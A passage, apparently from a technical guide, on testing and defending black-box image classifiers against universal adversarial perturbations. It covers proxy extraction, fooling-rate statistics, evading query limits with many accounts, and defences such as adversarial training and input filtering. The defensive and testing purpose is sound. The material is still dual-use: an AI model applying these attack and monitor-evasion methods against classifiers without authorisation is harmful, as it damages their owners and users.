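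The choice between targeted success and fooling rate can reverse a conclusion about transfer. Weng and colleagues computed universal patterns on VGG-19 for eight chosen classes. With the margin loss, these patterns produced the chosen label on 79.4% of images on VGG-19, but on only 0.8% on average across three other networks. They still changed 39.5% of the labels on those three networks. From targeted success alone, a reader would conclude that the patterns don't transfer.

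### Three controls

Random noise of the same ε shows how many labels would change without any optimisation. The noise should change every pixel value by exactly +ε or −ε, as most optimised patterns nearly do. Noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε has only 58% of that ℓ2 norm, which makes the optimised pattern look better by comparison. The pattern's own pixels can also be shuffled and used instead of noise, which keeps its values but destroys its structure.

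The second control is a perturbation made for the wrong class, such as the "traffic light" pattern added to images of violins. Suppose noise changes 9% of the labels, the wrong pattern 30% and the right one 33%. The optimisation then accounts for 24 percentage points, but only 3 come from making the pattern for violins. This is plausible because Benz and colleagues found that class-wise patterns also work well on other classes. The result would still reveal a weakness in the target, but one general pattern would probably have revealed it too.

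For the third control, the owner computes a perturbation on the target itself, using the same method, images and ε. This shows how much of a low result is due to transfer. DeiT-B, for example, resisted patterns from convolutional networks but not patterns computed on itself. Patterns from other networks sometimes do better than the target's own, so this control is not an upper limit.

### Sampling error

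A fooling rate p measured on n images has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way. With 50 images and a fooling rate of 33%, this gives

1.96 · √(0.33 · 0.67 / 50) = 0.13

The true rate for the class could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 46%. With 50 images per class, the rates for two classes would have to differ by about 18 points before the tester could distinguish the difference from chance. The tester would need about 340 images per class to narrow the interval to ±5 points.

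Rankings of individual classes are even less reliable. If all 1,000 ImageNet classes had a true rate of 33%, tests with 50 images each would give results from roughly 12% for the "most robust" class to 55% for the "most vulnerable". Gupta and colleagues did find real differences between classes, but a tester who singles out the most vulnerable classes should test them again on new images. A pattern chosen because it did best among several candidates should also be retested on new images.

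The formula fails when the observed rate is near 0% or 100%. For example, if none of 50 labels changes, it gives an interval of zero width, although a true rate of up to about 6% could produce the same result.

A tester can compare two patterns more precisely by using the same images for both. Suppose pattern A changes the labels of 20 out of 50 images and pattern B changes 14, including 12 that A also changes. Then only A changes the label on eight images and only B does on two, a difference of six images, or 12 percentage points. Treating the two results as separate samples gives an interval of plus or minus 18 points, but comparing them image by image narrows it to plus or minus 12.

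A paired bootstrap can compute an interval for more complicated comparisons. It draws many new samples from the tested images, keeping all the results for each image together, and recalculates the difference for each sample. The interval is the middle 95% of those differences. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports its results this way. For example, randomly resizing images while computing per-image perturbations lowered transfer from robust proxies by 9.71 points, with an interval from 9.01 to 10.43.

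These intervals reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of images. Retraining the proxy or restarting the optimisation would produce different patterns, and the tester can measure how much this changes the results only by repeating those steps.

### Finding the cause of a low result

The checks that need no queries to the black-box classifier come first. The first of these measures the pattern's fooling rate on the proxy, using images that the tester did not use to compute the pattern. If the pattern works on the images used to compute it but not on new ones, the tester probably needs to compute it from more images. If it fails on both, the optimisation is the first thing to check.

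Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, describe six ways in which a gradient-based attack can fail and a test for each. They designed the tests for per-image attacks, but most of them also suit universal patterns:

1. Check that the gradient exists and isn't zero.
2. Make tiny random changes to an image. If the loss varies by 10% or more on average, the gradient may be too noisy to follow.
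3. Check whether an earlier step gave a better result than the last one. Pintor and colleagues found that standard attacks in four popular software libraries returned the last result even when an earlier one had succeeded.
4. Check whether the loss was still improving. Their threshold is an improvement in the last ten steps of at least 1% of the loss's whole range.
5. Remove the limit on ε. If the attack still fails, the loss function is probably at fault, because an unlimited change could turn any image into one of another class.

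If the optimisation passes these checks and the pattern still fails at the intended budget, the proxy itself may resist universal patterns. The tester can then try a proxy with a different architecture or training method.

The sixth indicator is positive when a perturbation succeeds on the proxy but not on the target. The tester should first check the proxy's fidelity, especially on the classes in question. Low fidelity suggests a problem in the extraction step but doesn't prove it, since attacks made on some of Papernot and colleagues' weaker proxies transferred well. To test whether fidelity is the problem, the tester can train proxies on a quarter, half and all of the target's recorded answers, then try a few perturbations from each on the target. If the success rate rises with the number of answers, more queries will probably help.

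The noisy images from the control can also be used to compare the proxy with the target. The target has already labelled them, so the tester only needs to run the proxy on them and count how often the labels agree. A similar comparison revealed hidden differences in Moshruba and Parsa's experiment.

When fidelity and success on the proxy are high but success on the target is low, there are three main explanations: the pattern fits only this proxy, the target's architecture or training differs too much, or the target processes images differently before classifying them. Success on the proxy may be a poor guide to success on other networks. In Weng and colleagues' tests, targeted patterns trained on ResNet-50 and VGG-19 did about equally well on their own networks (77.0% and 79.4%), but on the same three other networks, ResNet-50's succeeded on 11.8% of images and VGG-19's on 0.8%.

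To check for overfitting to the proxy, the tester can train a second proxy on the same answers, with different starting weights or a different architecture, and try the pattern on it. If the pattern fails there too, it is probably too specific to the first proxy. If it works on several proxies from different families but not on the target, the image processing becomes a more likely cause, although the target could still differ from all of them.

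Resizing is easy to overlook. A common procedure scales an image's shorter side to 256 pixels and keeps the central 224 by 224. If the tester sends a 224-by-224 image, this magnifies the perturbation by 14% and cuts off the outer 23% of its area. Shrinking can do more damage. If the target halves an image's width and height by averaging blocks of four pixels, a single-pixel checkerboard of +10s and −10s averages to zero.

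Small differences in resizing can make per-image perturbations less effective. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017) reports that enlarging images from 330 to 331 pixels stopped perturbations from transferring effectively. *Efficient Project Gradient Descent for Ensemble Adversarial Attack* (2019) reports that the success rate fell because two common libraries resized images differently under the same nominal method.

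Universal patterns may be less fragile, since Park and colleagues found that they keep some of their effect when shifted. But *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Xu and Singh, 2022) found that patterns computed with standard methods aren't robust to changes such as rotation and contrast. Accounting for such changes when computing the pattern made it up to 23% more robust.

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (Croft, 2025) made a similar change to per-image attacks and improved transfer by up to 27%. However, the change can backfire. *The Scissors Effect* measured a loss of almost 10 points from random resizing with robust proxies, but only 2.3 points from random shifts. Before making this change, a tester can resize perturbed images in several plausible ways and check whether the pattern still works on the proxy. If it does,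 resizing is probably not the problem.

The last check, computing a perturbation on the target itself, needs the owner's help. If even that perturbation has little effect, the target seems to resist universal patterns at that budget. Some defences only make gradients hard to use, so the owner should run Pintor and colleagues' checks on this attack as well. Pintor and colleagues warn that passing every check does not rule out a stronger attack.

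Without this control, a tester can easily mistake poor transfer for robustness. Weng and colleagues trained patterns on an ordinary ResNet-50, using ImageNet photographs and six different losses. The patterns changed 78% to 95% of that network's own labels, but only 10% to 13% of labels on the most resistant of four adversarially trained ResNet-50s, hardly more than random noise changes on ordinary networks. The low figure may partly reflect the choice of proxy, since adversarially trained proxies worked better against such targets in Awad and colleagues' tests.

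### Comparing attacks under equal conditions

A weak result may also come from choosing an attack that looked better in its own paper than it is. Wang and colleagues ran more than 100 transfer attacks under common settings, mostly with a ResNet-50 proxy and a budget of 16/255. They tested each attack on 1,000 images against eight ordinary networks and five defences.

Several newer attacks did worse than an older one, VMI-FGSM, which stabilises each step by averaging gradients from nearby points. VMI-FGSM had an average success rate of 52.7%, compared with 36.3% for the later AI-FGTM and 39.9% for AdaMSI-FGM. Wang and colleagues attribute this to unfair comparisons. Some papers leave out strong earlier methods, while others compare attacks that transform the input image with attacks that only change how they use the gradient. The two types of attack can be combined, so Wang and colleagues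 recommend comparing attacks within each category and then testing whether attacks from different categories work well together.

Suya and colleagues found a similar problem with unequal access. A newer paper claimed that its attack beat an older query-based one, but this no longer held when Suya's team let the older attack use proxy models.

The benchmark's averages include results on the proxy itself, where most attacks succeed almost every time. Without the proxy, VMI-FGSM's average falls from 52.7% to 48.8%. The benchmark also gives each untargeted attack ten steps, although some compute many gradients per step and so take much longer. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting how much computation each attack uses, and Suya and colleagues argue for comparing attacks after equal running time. All the proxies were ready-made or specially trained networks, not copies of a target. The benchmark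 also did not test fixed universal patterns, so its rankings are a reason to try strong older methods first, but they don't show which method works best for class-wise patterns.

### Choosing proxies to estimate the risk

A failed transfer from one proxy is weak evidence about what an attacker with another proxy could do. Cox and Bunzel (2025) argue in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* that no test can cover every possible proxy and attack. They propose testing with a deliberately varied selection, including proxies both similar to the target and unlike it.

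Cox and Bunzel measure the similarity of two networks with centered kernel alignment (CKA). They feed both networks the same images, record which images produce similar activity in each layer, and compare the records to get a score from 0 to 1. They suggest using more than two proxies, with at least one scoring about 0.55 or higher and at least one about 0.35 or lower. A regression model would then estimate the risk from the results.

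*The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025) compared 20 convolutional networks and found no consistent correlation between how similar two networks are and how often attacks transfer between them. The paper also used two networks' similarity and numbers of layers to train a decision tree that predicts how often per-image attacks transfer between them. For black-box attacks, the tree's squared error was 95% to 99% lower than that of always guessing the average. But for the two standard gradient attacks, which most resemble what a tester would run on a proxy, its error was 6% to 19% higher than that of guessing the average.

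Even the good predictions may not depend on similarity. Klause and Bunzel split the network pairs at random, so the same networks probably appeared in both the training and test data. The tree could have identified many of them by their number of layers and learned which were easy to fool. Some of the underlying rates are also surprising. DeepFool's perturbations transferred 92% of the time, far more often than in Oliynyk and colleagues' tests, and one standard attack succeeded more often when it had to produce a chosen label (75%) than when any wrong label would do (46%).

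The suggested thresholds would be hard to meet. CKA scores between the 20 networks averaged 0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, only about four of the 190 pairs would score above 0.55 and about four below 0.35, so most targets would have no suitable proxy in one or both groups. Computing CKA also requires the target's internal activity, which only its owner can normally see. A tester without that access can still vary the proxies' architecture and training method, and report each proxy's result as well as the highest.

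## What the classifier's owner can do

An owner can make it harder to build a good proxy, or make the classifier resist the perturbations. The first defense addresses only part of the risk, because a tester can also compute perturbations on public models or search for them directly on the classifier.

### Returning labels only

The simplest restriction is to return only the top label, without probabilities. The classifier's accuracy stays the same, but users lose the confidence scores. Oliynyk and colleagues list five earlier papers that tested attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers with labels alone and with probabilities, using the same number of queries. With labels alone, the proxy's accuracy or fidelity was 2 to 35 points lower.

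An attacker can still train a good proxy when the classifier returns only labels. *D-ADD* (2025) cites a label-only attack whose proxy reached about 93% of the target's performance on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and up to 98% on MNIST. Shi and colleagues' main results suggest that returning only labels may reduce transfer more than it reduces the proxy's accuracy. It also blocks Willmott and colleagues' direct search, which needs scores, but not label-only attacks on single images.

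### Altering the answers

If customers need probabilities, the owner can distort them to mislead a proxy. *ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026) does this without changing the top label. The owner uses a small hidden network to estimate how much raising the probability of each class i would harm a proxy that learns from the answer. The target multiplies this estimate, Δ_i, by a strength λ, adds the product to the logarithm of the class's probability, and converts the results back to probabilities that sum to one.

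To protect the top label, the method limits λ separately for each image:

λ ≤ min_j (gap_j − m) / c_j

Here gap_j is the top class's lead over class j in log-probability, c_j is the rate at which the distortion closes that lead, and m is a reserve of 0.05. Only classes that gain on the top class limit λ. If the only such class trails by 4 and gains 10 per unit of strength, λ can be at most (4 − 0.05)/10 = 0.395.

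The distortion lowered the proxy's accuracy by 13.3 points on Tiny ImageNet, 17.4 on CIFAR-100 and 29.6 on CIFAR-10, while the target's accuracy stayed the same. Without the limit on λ, lowering the proxy's accuracy this much would also have lowered the target's by 22 to 33 points. The remaining drawbacks are two extra passes through a small network per query and less reliable probabilities for honest customers.

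But an attacker can train on the labels alone. Ullah and Khojasteh report that a proxy trained this way was more accurate than one trained on the distorted probabilities, by 17.1 points on CIFAR-100 and 29.7 points on CIFAR-10. These gains nearly equal the losses above, so switching to labels recovered almost all the lost accuracy. The defence thus removes the advantage of probabilities over labels, which was tiny in this experiment, and does not affect label-only extraction. The experiment measured the proxy's accuracy but did not test whether perturbations trained on it transfer to the classifier.

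Other output defences have similar limits. *MISLEADER* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the target with several different networks and averages their answers. The networks are trained to agree with the target on ordinary images while being hard to copy. The protection was much weaker when the service returned only labels. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) describes an attack that suppresses output distortions by averaging the answers to several altered versions of each image, though this takes more queries.

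Altering labels harms honest customers directly, so Oliynyk and colleagues tested two defences that changed only about 1% of labels. In most cases, the proxy's performance fell by no more than one point. A set of 45,000 answers would contain about 450 altered labels, which is probably too few to disrupt ordinary training. One of the two defences, which alters the outputs, was not designed to prevent extraction. Still, the researchers conclude that no current preventive method protects an image classifier against label-only attacks.

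### Limiting and monitoring queries

Cutting the budget from 45,000 queries to 1,000 lowered a ResNet-18 proxy's fidelity by 9 to 18 points, depending on the source of the images, in Oliynyk and colleagues' experiments with optimised queries. Transfer may fall further, since it rose much faster than accuracy in Shi and colleagues' tests. A limit of 1,000 queries would also exclude customers with a few thousand photographs to sort.

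Attackers can spread their queries over many accounts. Ullah and Khojasteh cite a campaign that Anthropic disclosed against its language model Claude, with more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. At that rate of about 670 exchanges per account, 45,000 queries to an image classifier would take only 68 accounts. The owner can also make each query take more computation. *Let Them Steal* (2026) describes schemes that do this without altering the outputs, by requiring the customer's computer to solve a calculation before it gets an answer.

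Monitoring works best when an attack looks different from normal use. A per-image attack sends hundreds of slightly altered copies of one picture, so a detector can compare each query with recent ones and flag near-duplicates. Extraction mostly sends different pictures, once each, so such a detector has little to flag. Some extraction methods, such as Papernot and colleagues' method and Jalwana and colleagues' boundary search, do query altered copies and should be easier to notice.

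Other detectors look for images unlike the classifier's training data. They may catch an attacker who sends unrelated pictures to a traffic-sign classifier, but not one who sends traffic signs. Cheng and colleagues consider this approach increasingly unreliable because attackers often have access to the same kinds of public images as the owner. Oliynyk and colleagues add that in most settings a monitor should not flag images that suit the classifier's task, since honest customers send them too.

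During an authorised test, the owner should record which limits and monitors were active. Otherwise, if one of them blocked the extraction, the resulting low fooling rate could be mistaken for robustness in the classifier.

### Watermarks

A watermark can help the owner prove that someone copied the model, but as Oliynyk and colleagues point out, it doesn't prevent the copying. It is even less useful against the attack described here, because the tester uses the proxy only to compute perturbations. The proxy never has to leave the tester's computer, so the owner may have nothing to examine. A watermark also doesn't stop the perturbation from changing the target's labels.

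### Training against a shared perturbation

Universal adversarial training makes the classifier itself more resistant. Shafahi and colleagues describe it as a contest over one number, the average loss. The pattern δ should raise the loss as far as the budget allows, and the network's weights w should keep it low even so:

min_w max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} (1/N) Σ_i L(w, x_i + δ, y_i)

Here y_i is the correct class of image x_i. Ordinary adversarial training instead finds a separate worst perturbation for each image. Because universal training has only one pattern, it can keep improving that pattern throughout training:

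1. Add the current δ to a batch of training images.
2. Adjust the weights to lower the average loss on these images.
3. Compute the average gradient for δ and move each of its values by ε in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Cut δ back to the budget and keep it for the next batch.

The method computes two gradients per batch, while undefended training computes one. A version that uses less compute obtains both gradients in a single backward pass. The table shows percentage accuracy for a CIFAR-10 network with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and gives compute as an approximate multiple of that used in undefended training.

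| Training | Cost | Clean images | Universal attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 1 | 95.2 | 9.2 |
| Per-image, one step | 2 | 91.4 | 51.0 |
| Per-image, seven steps | 8 | 87.3 | 86.1 |
| Universal | 2 | 93.5 | 91.8 |
| Universal, low-cost | 1 | 93.5 | 86.1 |

Universal training gave the best protection, with higher accuracy on clean images than the seven-step method and about a quarter of the computation. Shafahi and colleagues computed the attacks directly on the defended networks, so the results already cover an attacker with full access.

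On ImageNet, with a perturbation limit of 10/255, universal training raised AlexNet's accuracy under attack from 3.9% to 42.0% but lowered its clean accuracy from 56.4% to 49.5%. A version that takes less compute reached only 28.3% under attack. Universal training raised the accuracy under attack of ResNet-101, a much deeper network, from 7.2% to 74.4%.

Universal adversarial training gives much weaker protection against per-image attacks. A standard 20-step attack left a CIFAR-10 network trained this way with 17.2% accuracy, compared with 45.8% for one trained on seven-step perturbations. An owner who expects both kinds of attack therefore can't rely on universal training alone.

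Benz and colleagues replaced the shared pattern with a separate one for each class and updated them all during training. On CIFAR-10, this raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under attack from 88.5% to 93.0% and barely changed its accuracy on clean images. On ten ImageNet classes, a wider network improved from 81.3% to 90.4% under attack. Its accuracy on clean images was 91.0%, compared with 97.6% without any defence.

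Benz and colleagues describe one of their networks as almost immune, but they measured this with a single pattern for all classes. They also computed class-wise patterns on a defended network and show what these look like, but they don't report how much the patterns lower its accuracy. Since class-wise patterns were stronger than a single pattern against their undefended networks, an owner should test the defence against class-wise patterns before relying on it.

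Xu and Singh trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist universal patterns that still work after changes such as rotation and scaling. Training took 12 minutes and gave 90.1% accuracy on clean images, compared with 48 minutes and 83.5% for standard adversarial training. They then applied random changes to new patterns and counted how often a pattern still fooled the network on at least 60% of images. This happened in 0.4% of cases with their training and 0.2% with standard adversarial training. A pattern that fooled the network on half of the images would not count, so the low figures don't rule out a serious weakness.

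### Repairing a finished classifier

An owner may not be able to retrain a large network from scratch. In *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025) instead fine-tune a trained network with at most 5% of its training data. They noticed that targeted universal patterns lower the entropy in the network's deeper layers, meaning that a few features dominate the prediction. Their method creates images that produce this low entropy and trains the network to classify them correctly, without computing any universal patterns.

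The repair took 19 minutes on average for seven networks. Patterns computed on the original networks produced the chosen label on 79.4% of images before the repair and 2.8% after it. Accuracy on unmodified images fell by about two percentage points.

The repair was less effective when the attacker could use the repaired network. New patterns computed on six repaired networks succeeded on 23.6% of images on average, and on 40.9% for the most vulnerable network. Patterns trained on a proxy extracted from a repaired target might succeed on between 2.8% and 23.6% of images, but nobody seems to have tested this.

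Sun and colleagues also tested attackers who designed patterns to avoid the entropy method. These patterns succeeded on less than 1% of images against the repaired ResNet-50. But they seem to have been computed on the original network, because even those made without the entropy adjustment succeeded on only 0.1% of images, while patterns recomputed on the repaired ResNet-50 reached 11.5%. This test is therefore weak evidence about an attacker who has both the method and the repaired weights.

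For class-wise perturbations, the untargeted results are more relevant. The repair lowered the average fooling rate from 90.7% to 30.0%, but VGG-19 was still fooled on 55.9% of images. Sun and colleagues suggest that untargeted patterns leave a different trace, since entropy did not clearly separate images containing them from clean images. They do not report results for untargeted attacks recomputed on the repaired networks.

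The researchers also compared their method with other defences. Feature regeneration, which adds layers that repair damaged features, reduced targeted attack success to 1.1% but lowered clean accuracy by 2.2 points. DensePure, which cleans each image several times with a diffusion model and takes a majority vote over the resulting predictions, reduced success to 1.0% but lowered clean accuracy by 12.1 points. The adversarial training method TRADES reduced success to 2.2% and lowered clean accuracy by 11.0 points. Two methods that limit unusually large feature values left success above 55%. The researchers recomputed attacks only for their own method, so the attack success rates reported for the other defences may be too low.

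### Filtering the input

Input filtering is meant to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the classifier. DensePure is one example, and other filters compress the image or add random noise. According to *Keep It Real* (2025), such a filter should work regardless of how the owner built or trained the classifier. This makes filtering attractive for a system that the owner can't retrain.

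Filtering can also damage ordinary images. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) reports that diffusion filters reduce accuracy on images that differ slightly from the training data, for example in colour. Its tests include only attackers who don't adapt to the filter. *Keep It Real* criticises a similar gap in earlier work, where researchers tested an improved filter only against the attack that had broken the previous version.

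A filter can be much less effective against an attacker who adapts to it. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested JPEG compression and random noise on images of web-shop pages shown to AI agents. When the attacker did not know about the filter, accuracy was 40.0% with compression and 39.6% with noise. When the attacker adapted the perturbation to the filter, accuracy fell to 8.3% with compression and 12.1% with noise. Part of that drop arises because the lower figures count the worst of several perturbations for each page. The study used only 60 pages and a new perturbation for each, so it is indirect evidence about universal patterns.

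Attackers can also train universal patterns to withstand distortion. Xu and Singh trained an ImageNet pattern on a broad mix of changes that did not include JPEG compression. In 73.3% of trials with compression, the pattern still fooled the classifier on at least 60% of images. But they compressed the pattern before adding it to the images, whereas a filter compresses the combined image. An owner should therefore test a filter on images that already contain the pattern, using patterns trained with that filter applied.

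A classifier can refuse to answer when an input looks suspicious, instead of trying to clean it. *A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification* (Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues, 2025) reports that this gave much higher accuracy than an undefended network, even when the attacker had full access. The tests used radio signals, so the result may not carry over to photographs.

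### When a robust model becomes a proxy

Publishing a robust model can help people attack other classifiers. Shafahi and colleagues computed per-image perturbations on each of five CIFAR-10 networks and tested them on the others. Perturbations computed on the network trained to resist universal perturbations lowered the other four networks' average accuracy to 35.4%. When the undefended network was the proxy, the other four averaged 74.9%. Awad and colleagues also found that adversarially trained proxies worked better in most cases.

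The robust network was nevertheless a much harder target. It kept 90.0% accuracy against perturbations from the undefended proxy, while the undefended network kept only 22.0% against perturbations from the robust one. The proxy that hurt the robust network most was one trained on seven-step perturbations, which lowered its accuracy to 70.4%. A robust network therefore resists ordinary proxies, but an owner who publishes its weights gives attackers a better proxy to use against other classifiers.

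Keeping the weights private avoids most of this trade-off. A tester could still train a proxy by copying a robust target's labels on ordinary images, but that proxy wouldn't necessarily be robust or have the gradients that make robust models such effective proxies.
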